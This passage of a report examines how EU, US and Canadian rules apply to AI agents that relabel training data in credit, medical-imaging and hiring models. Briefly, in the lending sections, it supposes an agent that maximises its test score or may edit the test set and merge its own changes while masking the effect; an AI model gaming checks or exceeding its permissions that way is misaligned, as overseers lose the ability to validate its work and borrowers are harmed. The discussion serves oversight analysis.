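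The original provider must then help the new one. Since the July amendments, this help expressly includes supplying sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The lender might benefit most from a warning that the model is unreliable for people with irregular incomes. The original provider can avoid these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

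Vendors of data-cleaning agents have a different duty under Article 25(4), which requires a company that supplies tools, services, components or processes for a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the provider. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Recital 88 mentions tools and services for training and retraining models, which suggests that the duty applies even if the agent only prepares the data and is not part of the finished credit model.

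The July amendments added fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaching the duties in Article 25(2) and (4). Free and open-source tools are exempt from Article 25(4) unless they are general-purpose AI models. A lender that runs the open-source package cleanlab therefore can't demand the agreement that Article 25(4) requires from its developers, and has to investigate the method's weaknesses itself.

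### Accuracy and automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR already requires personal data to be accurate for the purpose at hand, and organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. Under Article 5(2), the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must be able to demonstrate compliance. A lender that lets an agent overwrite 20,000 values without keeping the originals would find it difficult to do so.

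The designer who repaid on time has the clearest case for a correction. If the training record identifies the designer and contains the word "defaulted", it is wrong, and they can demand a correction under Article 16. But they have no reason to suspect a mistake unless they ask for a copy of their data.

An estimated income is easier to defend if the lender marks it as an estimate. Flipping labels to equalise two groups is harder to defend, because it could mean recording that an employer hired a woman when it didn't. Storing the new label in a separate column, as a training target rather than a fact about her, would reduce the risk. Reweighting avoids the problem because it leaves her record unchanged.

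Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied scores and lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants would be less protected, because the agency would not have to explain the score and the lender might not be able to.

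This reasoning probably does not extend to the label flips that shaped the score, because a score concerns a particular applicant, whereas the agent changes a batch of old records before anyone knows who will apply. Article 22 therefore lets the rejected photographer have a person reconsider the refusal, but probably not the data change behind it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to assess their personal data. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but a complex formula alone would not be. If the company claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to submit the information to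 the authority or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

Under this judgment, the lender might tell the photographer that a higher income would have led to approval. That explanation could be true and still leave out the 110 flipped labels, which belong to other people. The photographer suffered the loss but may find nothing wrong in their own record. The designer can challenge a wrong record, but it may not have caused them any loss. A data protection authority is better placed to connect the wrong record to the photographer's loss, because it can investigate without a complaint from either person and demand access to the lender's data and records.

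## Healthcare

The EU's high-risk requirements for medical AI are still to come, but in the United States a company can already ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise changes to a medical device in advance. Normally the FDA has to review any significant change before the company can sell the new version, so a company that retrained a tumour-detection program every month could need up to twelve reviews a year. Under a federal law of December 2022, the company can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises both, the company can make the planned changes without another review.

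FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) explains what a change control plan for an AI device should contain. Plans are optional and the guidance isn't binding, but a company with an authorised plan must follow it. A significant change that departs from the plan is likely to need a new submission, and a company that skips this step risks seizure of the device or a court injunction.

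### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists the specific changes the company plans to make. The FDA recommends including only a few, each of which the company can test. The company also states how often it expects to update the device, and whether every hospital will get the same update or some will get their own versions. Updates could come once a year or continuously, but they must keep the device within its intended use.

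The company also has to state in this part whether each modification is automatic or manual. The FDA calls a modification automatic if software implements it, and manual if it involves a person's input, review or decision. This distinction applies to the model update, not to changes in the training data. If an agent relabels 300 scans without human review and an engineer then approves the retrained model, the company could describe the update as manual.

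The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates and suggests that companies limit what the software may change. In a webinar on FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials confirmed that the guidance covers devices that learn continuously, but strongly encouraged companies to discuss plans for such devices with the agency before applying.

The modification protocol explains how the company will make and test each change. It has four components:

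- **Data management** covers how the company will collect, label and store new data, and how it will keep the test data away from the developers.
- **Retraining** covers which parts of the model may change and what triggers a new round. The trigger could be a certain amount of new data or a shift in the data. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an article on the principles behind such plans, also mentions a fixed weekly or monthly schedule.
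- **Performance evaluation** sets the tests and the pass marks in advance. If a new version fails and the company can't resolve the problem, it records the failure and doesn't release the version.
- **Update procedures** cover how the company will release the new version, inform users and monitor the results.

An appendix to the guidance lists example questions to consider for each component, and several apply directly to automatic data changes. The FDA asks whether the company will automate any of its labelling, and whether the labelling method differs from the one used for the original authorisation. It also asks how the company will handle missing values, which records it will remove, and whether it can roll back an update. The FDA sets no maximum error rate for automated labels.

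The guidance recommends comparing each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version. Suppose a company compared each version only with the previous one and tolerated a loss of one percentage point each time. A program that initially found 92 per cent of tumours could find only 80 per cent after twelve monthly updates without failing a test.

The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias, and explains how the protocol controls the risks. It must also cover how the changes affect one another. For instance, adding a new type of scanner might be harmless alone, but not if the labelling software makes more mistakes on that scanner's images.

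### A device that relabels scans every month

A hypothetical American company sells a program that marks possible lung tumours on adults' CT scans. Each month, its software agent searches partner hospitals' records and relabels about 300 training scans, and the company retrains the model. Under its authorised plan, the agent may change "no tumour" to "tumour present" only if a biopsy confirmed a tumour. It may make the opposite change only if two years of follow-up scans showed no growth.

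The new model must find at least 90 per cent of the tumours in a fixed test set without raising more false alarms than the original. An employee approves each release. The plan also sets minimum specifications for additional scanners.

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The agent relabels 300 scans under the two rules, and the model passes the tests | Fits the plan |
| The same, but the model finds only 88% of the test tumours | The company records the failure and keeps the old model |
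| The program accepts images from a new scanner that meets the specifications, and passes the tests | Fits the plan |
| The agent relies on a language model's reading of the radiologist's report instead of a biopsy | New submission |
| Software releases the update without an employee's approval | Outside the plan, so probably a new submission |
| The program also detects collapsed lungs | New submission |
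| The company sells the program for use on children | New submission |

The fourth row follows from one of the FDA's examples. A company retrains its ventilator software for a particular group of patients, as planned, but the reference standard, which is the method for establishing the right answer for each case, has to differ from the one in its protocol. The company must make a new submission even though the FDA had authorised the retraining.

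The FDA's review can therefore cover the rule behind the label changes, but it does not cover the individual changes. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, nobody at the agency has to look at the 300 scans.

If the rule itself has a weakness, the monthly tests may fail to detect the effect. Suppose the test set contains 1,000 tumours, of which 20 are of an unusual type. The original program finds 920, including 18 of the unusual ones. After several rounds of retraining on bad labels, the program finds none of the unusual tumours but still finds 902 of the others, so it passes with a score of 90.2 per cent. The FDA asks companies which high-risk groups they will test separately, so this company should have set a separate target for unusual tumours.

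Language models make the labels harder to assess. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses language-model judges, whose scores can influence which version a company releases. It notes that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for these judges. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices (FDA, 2026) extends the independence expected of human adjudicators to language models, but it doesn't specify the evidence needed for a change that a language-model judge selected. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each such change, though nobody has yet tested how practical that would be.

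### The plans authorised so far

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of them (5.4 per cent) had a predetermined change control plan. Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and think there are still unidentified barriers to using these plans.

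Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024 (16.7 per cent). *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. The studies must have counted differently, because 28 plans in 2024 and 22 in 2025 already total more than 43. This is partly because the public records are inconsistent. For nine of the 34 radiology devices, the FDA's database did not match the device's own summary, and the researchers had to resolve the differences by hand.

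The radiology plans mostly allow companies to retrain on new data, support more equipment or optimise the algorithm. According to Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, Apple's plan for its irregular heart rhythm feature defines both a "region of potential changes" to the algorithms and the tests that would support those changes.

At least one company has published details of an update it made under a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* concerns Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The retrained version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient could appear in both the training and the test data, and the company had to confirm that the new version was not meaningfully worse for any tested subgroup. Fibresolve is a locked device, meaning its model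 doesn't change during use.

It is unclear from the public evidence whether any authorised plan allows retraining without a person's approval. The radiology summaries neither specified how much drift would trigger retraining nor described continuous monitoring of performance. *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for governing medical AI after its release, reports that devices on the market are generally locked and that changes go through controlled validation. Fully automatic retraining therefore seems rare, if it happens at all.

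Even versions released one at a time are harder to evaluate than a device that never changes. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) attributes this to possible changes in both the model and the test data. Suppose the original lung program found 90 per cent of the tumours in scans from 2025, and a retrained version finds 92 per cent in scans from 2026. The model may have improved, or the new scans may be easier. The company can find out by running both versions on both sets of scans.

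Canada has taken a similar approach to planned changes. In 2023, its regulator, Health Canada, published joint principles with the FDA and the UK's MHRA. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, these call for companies to define planned changes clearly and in a form that others can verify. Health Canada's 2025 guidance on machine-learning devices divides a plan into a description of the changes, a protocol and an impact assessment. A company with an authorised plan can make the listed changes without applying for an amended licence each time, but it can't use the plan to alter the device's intended use. The EU's AI Act doesn't specify how detailed such a plan has to be.

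### When treatment changes the records

A medical model can damage its own future training data by working well. Suppose that, of 1,000 intensive-care patients with a certain pattern of test results, 300 would die under ordinary care. A hospital introduces a model that raises an alert whenever a patient's risk of death is above 20 per cent. Staff act on 80 per cent of the alerts, and the extra treatment halves the risk for those patients. The death rate in the new records is then

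observed rate = r × (1 − a × e) = 0.30 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18

where r is the death rate under ordinary care, a is the share of alerts that staff act on and e is the reduction in risk from the treatment. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, it will estimate the risk at 18 per cent and stop raising alerts. If staff then go back to ordinary care, about 120 more of the next 1,000 patients will die. No one made an error in the data. Every death and every survival in the records is correct, so a label repair program would have nothing to fix.

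Vaid and colleagues simulated this problem in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023), using 130,000 intensive-care admissions from hospitals in New York and Boston. They varied how often staff followed the model and how well the treatment worked. After one retraining, a model that predicted deaths raised many more false alarms when still set to catch 90 per cent of them. Its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, fell by 9 to 39 per cent.

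One model can also spoil the data used to train another. When the researchers trained the mortality model after a model for kidney injury was already in use, the mortality model lost 8 to 15 per cent of its specificity. No method of updating worked in every scenario. The researchers simulated the treatments and their effects, so the figures can't predict the loss at a particular hospital. In practice, doctors would treat many of these patients without an alert, which would make the effect smaller.

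Vaid and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model. With a record of each alert and the treatment that followed, developers can at least distinguish patients who were never in danger from those whom the treatment saved. Leaving out everyone who triggered an alert would not work, because few of the sickest patients would remain in the data. An alert can also change a model's inputs, such as the number of blood tests that staff order, which the DoctorAgents system used as a predictor.

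A different loop arises when a device influences the labels. Suppose the lung program examines scans containing 200 tumours and misses 20. Radiologists working alone would find 16 of those 20, but radiologists who have seen the program's "no tumour" result find only ten. If they also confirm the 180 tumours that the program found, their reports will list 190. A company that uses these reports as the reference standard will calculate that the program finds 95 per cent of tumours (180 of 190), when the true figure is 90 per cent (180 of 200). If the ten tumours that the radiologists also missed enter the training data as "no tumour", the next version will learn to miss others like them.

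The FDA's appendix covers part of this problem. In it, the FDA asks whether errors in the reference standard are independent of the device's errors. It also asks how the company will keep its data relevant as clinical practice changes, but not specifically whether the device caused the change. The biopsy rule in the hypothetical plan helps only partly, because doctors rarely order a biopsy when neither the program nor the radiologist has flagged anything suspicious.

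AI-written records create a similar problem. Some hospitals use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. A doctor may sign a draft that leaves out a patient's occasional chest pain. Another program that extracts labels from the notes, as RadOnc-GPT did for cancer patients, may then record "no symptoms", and this label looks like a human judgement because the doctor signed the note.

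The risk may be greater if developers train the next note-writing model on such notes. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the previous one, and found that the models lost information about rare cases first. Keeping a tenth of the original human text greatly reduced the damage. The experiment used general text, not medical notes, so it doesn't show how quickly this would happen in a hospital. But rare cases often matter most in medicine, which is a good reason to mark which parts of a note software wrote and to keep the recording or the doctor's corrections where privacy rules allow.

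### What manufacturers, hospitals and clinicians have to do

The manufacturer is responsible for most duties related to the training data. It must follow its change plan, document each change and keep the device safe and effective. The FDA recommends that the manufacturer tell users the device has a change plan and, after an update, describe the data used for it and the device's current performance. The manufacturer also needs its own monitoring. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture a gradual decline in accuracy, because such a decline isn't a reportable event.

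Some hospital software is outside the FDA's control. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the law excludes administrative software, electronic patient records and some programs that advise clinicians. To qualify for the exclusion, an advisory program must, among other things, let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendation. That review doesn't cover the training labels, which clinicians almost never see.

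Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that academic medical centres need a separate regulatory framework for models they build themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks the government should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

A 2024 rule issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act also prohibits hospitals that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", whether or not the tools use AI. Since May 2025 the rule has required these hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but not this duty.

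The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, so it may not cover a tool affected by a bad data change. The lung program's only input is a scan. If the agent wrongly relabelled tumours mainly in Black patients' scans, the program could become worse for Black patients without using race as an input. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital would first have to discover the problem, for example by comparing missed tumours across groups after each update.

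From January 2025, a separate federal rule required developers of certified health-record software to give users details of the predictive tools they supplied, including which patients the training data covered and how well those patients represented the wider population. It did not require a separate item for automatically changed labels. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements. A hospital would do better to put these requirements in its contracts, along with a duty to announce any change to the labelling rules, than to depend on the federal rule.

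A clinician's duty is to the patient, so a radiologist who sees a tumour has to report it even if the program doesn't mark it. A court judging a mistake would normally ask whether the radiologist met the professional standard of care. Nobody can reasonably expect the radiologist to know that an agent relabelled 300 training scans last month. But the radiologist's report may become a label in the next round of training, and it will be more useful if they write down their own finding before looking at the program's.

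## Lending

A lender rarely learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, whereas a hospital can often find out later whether a patient had a tumour. If the lender trains its credit model only on the people it accepted, the model learns from an unusually safe group but is used to assess everyone who applies. Lenders have long responded by estimating labels for the people they refused, a practice called reject inference.

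### Labels for loans that nobody made

Suppose a lender accepts 6,000 loan applicants and rejects 4,000. Of those it accepts, 10 per cent default. The lender assumes that rejected applicants are three times as risky, so it labels 30 per cent of them "defaulted". That rate happens to be right for the rejected salaried applicants, whom it mostly turned down because of old debts. But it rejected most of the freelancers only because they had no payslips, and just 12 per cent of them would have defaulted.

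| | Salaried | Freelance |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5,500 | 500 |
| Accepted and defaulted | 550 | 50 |
| Rejected | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Rejected and labelled "defaulted" | 750 | 450 |
| Rejected and would really have defaulted | 750 | 180 |
| Default rate in the new training data | 16.25% | 25% |
| True default rate | 16.25% | 11.5% |

Suppose, for simplicity, that the next model predicts default risk only from how applicants earn their living, and approves anyone whose estimated risk is below 20 per cent. It will refuse every freelancer, although freelancers are the safer group. The lender then makes no loans to freelancers, so it never collects the repayment data that could show the assumption is wrong.

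Leaving out the rejected applicants would instead lead the model to estimate a 10 per cent risk for both groups, which is much too low for salaried applicants. A method called augmentation gives the accepted borrowers extra weight so that they represent everyone who applied. Each accepted freelancer would count four times (2,000 ÷ 500) and each salaried borrower about 1.45 times, but the estimated risk within each group would still be 10 per cent. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) explains that augmentation assumes the probability of default doesn't depend on whether the lender accepted the loan. None of the empirical studies of augmentation that it reviews found a significant improvement.

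In self-learning, a model trained on accepted borrowers labels some of the rejected ones, and the lender adds these to the training data and repeats the process. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) proposes a version with separate training procedures for the labelling and final models. This version beat ordinary self-learning and earlier methods on a real credit dataset. The paper also introduces a way to compare methods without inventing labels for the rejected applicants, because invented labels are themselves guesses and can't show whether a model's predictions are right.

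*AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of loans to small businesses in Malaysia, built a model from approved applicants and used it to score 264 rejected ones. The model rated 256 of them high risk and the other eight medium risk. The paper concludes that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk, but nobody knows which of the 264 would have repaid. This reasoning is circular because the model learned only from people the lender had already approved, so its agreement with the rejections is weak evidence that they were right.

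A lender can test its assumption directly by lending to a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse. Suppose it lends $5,000 each to 100 of the rejected freelancers and 12 default. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the default rate among rejected freelancers runs from about 6 to 20 per cent, which excludes the assumed 30 per cent. The defaults cost at most $60,000, and the other 88 borrowers pay interest. The lender could instead buy data on how rejected applicants repaid loans elsewhere, but this isn't realistic for every institution, and the data would omit anyone whom every lender refused.

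The risks grow if a software agent chooses the assumption. An agent that tries to maximize its test score would have repayment outcomes only for accepted borrowers, much as staff in the compliance-screening simulation rarely saw the cases the program had cleared. The lender should also mark each estimated label as inferred. Otherwise a label repair program could later treat the 450 supposed freelance defaults as evidence and change the labels of real freelancers who repaid.

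### The US guidance on model risk

On 17 April 2026, the three main US banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of models, with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The agencies are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

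The guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", in which reviewers criticise a model and get it changed where necessary. They need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. A reviewer who reads 300 altered records but can't stop the retraining doesn't provide effective challenge.

Several other parts concern training data. Testing may include critically assessing the data's quality and relevance. Validation, which checks whether a model performs as expected, includes examining the model's assumptions and how the developers selected the data. A bank normally validates a model before first using it, and when it does so again depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. A lender that retrains every month therefore has a reason to validate more than once a year, though the agencies set no schedule.

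Banks should also identify the individuals responsible for development, validation and monitoring, and address conflicts of interest between them. For example, an engineer whose bonus depends on the model's accuracy would be a poor choice to validate label flips that raised that accuracy. The same principles apply to data, parameter values and complete models from vendors. Even if a vendor keeps its code or data secret, the bank should try to understand what data the vendor used to develop the model.

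The guidance is not binding. The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can act if poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. If the hypothetical lender's 400,000 past loans averaged $5,000, they would come to only $2 billion. A smaller bank might still find the guidance relevant if it relied on many complex models. The guidance does not cover lenders that aren't banks.

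### The agent that edits the data

Footnote 3 of SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers the lender's linear credit model, but probably not the agent that rewrites that model's training data. It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them.

| Part of the pipeline | Within SR 26-2? |
|---|---|
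| Linear credit model | Yes |
| Label repair program based on logistic regression | Probably, as a model in its own right |
| Fixed rule that corrects a label from the payment ledger | No |
| Language-model agent that decides which labels to flip | No |

If a conventional label repair program flips the labels, a validator has reason to question the program's assumption that errors are equally likely for all borrowers. Oddly, if the bank replaces that program with a less predictable language model, the tool is no longer covered. Footnote 3 leaves the bank to determine suitable controls for it through its own risk management.

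The bank still has to consider the data when it validates the credit model, which could make up for some of this. Suppose freelancers hold 4,000 of the lender's loans and 400 of them defaulted. The agent flips 110 freelancers' labels from "repaid" to "defaulted" and ten the other way, so the training data now show 500 defaults. The retrained model puts freelancers' default rate at 12.5 per cent. A validator then compares the model's predictions with the recorded outcomes:

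| Labels used in the comparison | Predicted defaults | Recorded defaults | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the agent's changes | 500 | 500 | Accurate |
| Original labels | 500 | 400 | 25% too many |

The validator will find the problem only by using the original labels. Someone who looks critically at data quality should ask for them, but the agencies don't tell banks to keep the values that a program overwrites.

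Even a thorough check of the data may not show what the agent can do. The agent might, for example, have permission to edit the test set or merge its own changes and still produce a harmless batch that month. Validating the data can catch bad changes in a particular dataset if the bank has kept the originals, but it's a poor substitute for controls on the agent.

In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies would soon publish a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned. There was no public sign of the request by early December.

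The OCC has addressed part of the gap on its own. On 4 November it issued a framework for examiners assessing banks' use of "super intelligence", the term it now uses for AI following an executive order. The framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2 covers the others (OCC, 2026). It advises examiners to consider the consequences of a failure and how much the bank has delegated, rather than how sophisticated the technology is. A simple agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, an agent with permission to rewrite repayment labels deserves close attention even if it is simple.

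Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that, under the framework, a bank may consider the quality, representativeness and lineage (origin and history) of its data, including new data from synthetic generation, feedback or a model's outputs. The choice between prior approval and live monitoring may depend on how serious and reversible the consequences are. These points give examiners good questions to ask about the lender's agent, but the framework creates no duties for banks and applies only to those the OCC supervises.

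State regulators have taken a similar step. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that they supervise about 79 per cent of US banks and that their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI. For vendors, four federal regulators have proposed new guidance on managing third-party risk, and this guidance will also be non-binding. Comments are open until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

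### Reasons for a refusal

Borrowers can't enforce SR 26-2, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) gives them rights against any lender, bank or not. A lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, the applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low.

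The freelance photographer might receive a notice that gives "irregular income" as the main reason. Like an explanation under EU law, the notice could be accurate and still leave out the flipped labels. If a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must relate to the factors the system actually scored, which don't include other people's repayment labels. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender also need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The 110 flipped labels are part of why irregular income counted so heavily, so the photographer has no right to be told about them.

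The notice is more useful if the lender changed the applicant's own data. Suppose the photographer left the income box empty, software filled in $25,000, and the lender then gave "insufficient income" as the reason in the notice. The photographer knows what they earn and can send a tax return. It would help if the lender also mentioned that it used an estimate.

Regulation B also requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. These records help to reconstruct the decision to refuse the photographer, but the rule doesn't expressly cover the training data.

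### Discrimination without intent

The ECOA prohibits discrimination on grounds that include race, sex, religion, national origin, marital status and age, but not freelance status. But suppose most of the lender's freelance applicants are women, so the wrong labels reduce approvals for women more than for men, though nobody intended this. The traditional claim would be disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group and the lender either can't justify it or could have met its needs in a less harmful way.

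In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, removed claims based on an action's discriminatory effects from Regulation B, which it writes, with effect from 21 July. According to KPMG (2026), the CFPB reasons that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics doesn't refer to the effects of an action. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule guts the agency's fair-lending enforcement.

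The CFPB can decide which cases it brings, but courts interpret the Act. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it remains unclear whether courts will agree with the agency. Applicants can still sue under the Act, though they can no longer cite the regulation in support. In 2015 the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. States can also use their own laws. In July 2025 a student lender, Earnest, agreed to pay $2.5 million after the Massachusetts attorney general alleged, among other things, that its underwriting model had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants.

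The new rule makes unintentional harm from a data change harder to challenge, and deliberate corrections also carry legal risk. A lender that reweights men's and women's records to equalise approvals intentionally uses sex, so a refused man might claim intentional discrimination. Restoring the correct repayment labels is much safer because the lender changes each record to match what the borrower did, regardless of sex.

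Lenders may also have trouble finding the harm. Regulation B generally prohibits them from asking applicants about race or sex, with exceptions for mortgages and a few other cases. Lenders often estimate race from surnames and addresses instead, and errors in those estimates can hide a pattern in the label flips. EU rules, by contrast, allow developers under strict conditions to use data on ethnic origin to look for bias.

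### Disputing a credit report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers the information that credit bureaus sell to lenders. A bureau must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". If a consumer disputes an entry, the bureau generally has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete information that it finds inaccurate or can't verify. Companies that supply the information must investigate disputes that the bureau passes on to them.

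Whether this helps the freelance designer depends on where the wrong label ends up. If the agent changes "repaid" to "defaulted" only in the lender's training copy, the designer has nothing to dispute, because their credit report stays the same and the Act's definition of a credit report excludes a lender's own records of its dealings with a customer. If the change spreads to the system that reports to the bureaus, the designer may see a default on their report and can challenge it. Restricting the agent to a separate copy of the data prevents this more serious error, but the designer will probably never discover a wrong label in that copy.

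The credit-data company that recorded lump-sum payments as missed instalments is easier to challenge. A freelancer can dispute the entry, and the bureau must correct it if the investigation confirms the mistake. But the Act doesn't expressly require lenders to correct old copies of the entry in their training data or retrain their models, so the error can still affect decisions about other people.

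A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the bureau and explain the rights to a free copy and to dispute errors. But if every entry is correct, these rights help the photographer no more than the EU's SCHUFA judgment would, and that judgment probably doesn't cover the label flips either.

### Canada's broader definition

In Canada, *Guideline E-23* (2025), issued by the banking and insurance regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to all federally regulated financial institutions in proportion to their size and risk, with no $30 billion threshold. It isn't a statute, but it sets out what OSFI expects institutions to do, whereas the US agencies say they won't criticise a bank for departing from their own guidance.

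OSFI's *Guideline E-23* defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, explicitly including AI, that processes input data to generate results. An agent that estimates missing incomes or judges repayment labels fits this definition. Some respondents to the consultation asked for a narrower one, but the regulator replied in the letter accompanying the guideline that it had kept the definition "intentionally broad". A Canadian bank would therefore have to assess the agent as well as the credit model. It would also enter the agent in its inventory of models unless it found the agent's risk negligible.

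Under OSFI's guideline, developers should also use data that are accurate, representative and traceable, with documented lineage and provenance. A file containing only the new labels would not meet that standard. OSFI recognises that data can be synthetic or come from proxy sources, and its guideline covers data from vendors. The guideline separates the roles of a model's owner, developer, reviewer, approver and user, although one person or unit may sometimes hold more than one. At the lender, this separation would make it harder to blame the reviewer of a sample for the approver's decision.

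Guidance on self-adjusting models is less specific. OSFI warns that models with "dynamic self-learning" may become common and asks institutions to consider alternative controls for autonomous models. A secondary summary, *OSFI Guideline E-23 (2027)*, also lists "autonomous re-parametrization", in which a model resets its own internal values, among the AI risks the guideline identifies.

The more practical provision concerns risk ratings, which determine how closely and how often an institution reviews a model. The institution should revisit a rating after a trigger such as a fall in performance or a material change in the model's data. A lender could argue that 2,000 label flips are immaterial because they affect only 0.5 per cent of its loans. It would do better to count how many lending decisions the flips change in each group, as it would when deciding which changes need prior approval.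 Otherwise the model could recalibrate every month on slightly worse labels without triggering a review of its rating.

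## Recruitment

Unlike a repayment label, which records something the borrower did, a recruitment label usually records something the employer did, such as inviting an applicant to an interview. It can be accurate and still be a poor measure of the applicant's ability. If an employer turned down a good candidate in 2022, "rejected" is the correct label, and no record comparable to a payment ledger shows that the decision was a mistake. A label repair program may make things worse by wrongly flagging the label "hired" for a former musician who became an accountant, as it did the freelance designer's "repaid".

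### From a résumé to a training example

Software may also alter an applicant's record several times before a model trains on it. For example, a bookkeeper who recently earned a certificate in SQL, a database language, applies for a job as a data analyst. A parser splits the résumé into fields such as job titles and qualifications, but misses the certificate because it is in a side column. A language model summarises the record and shortens "basic French" to "French". Another program infers from the old job titles that the bookkeeper can use spreadsheets. The employer then rejects the application, and the record enters next year's training data with the label "rejected", so the next model learns from it as an example of an applicant without a certificate.

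Experts told the California Civil Rights Council (2024) that employers commonly use such tools at every stage of hiring, including to screen résumés and analyse interviews. Vendors publish little about how they prepare the data, but the complaint in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026) quotes the patent, marketing and engineering posts of one vendor, Eightfold. Eightfold gives each applicant a "Match Score" from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. A language model first compares the applicant's experience with the job description. Other programs then calculate features such as the overlap in skills, the applicant's likely future job titles and the chance that they would join a company like the one hiring. A final model combines these features. Eightfold trained it on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs, with outcomes such as interviews, offers and hires.

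Each of those outcomes is a different label, so someone who received an offer but took another job is a success by one measure and a failure by another. According to the engineering post, the training features date from the original application, which keeps later edits out of the data. But this would also preserve a parsing mistake like the missing certificate.

### Why deleting a column is not enough

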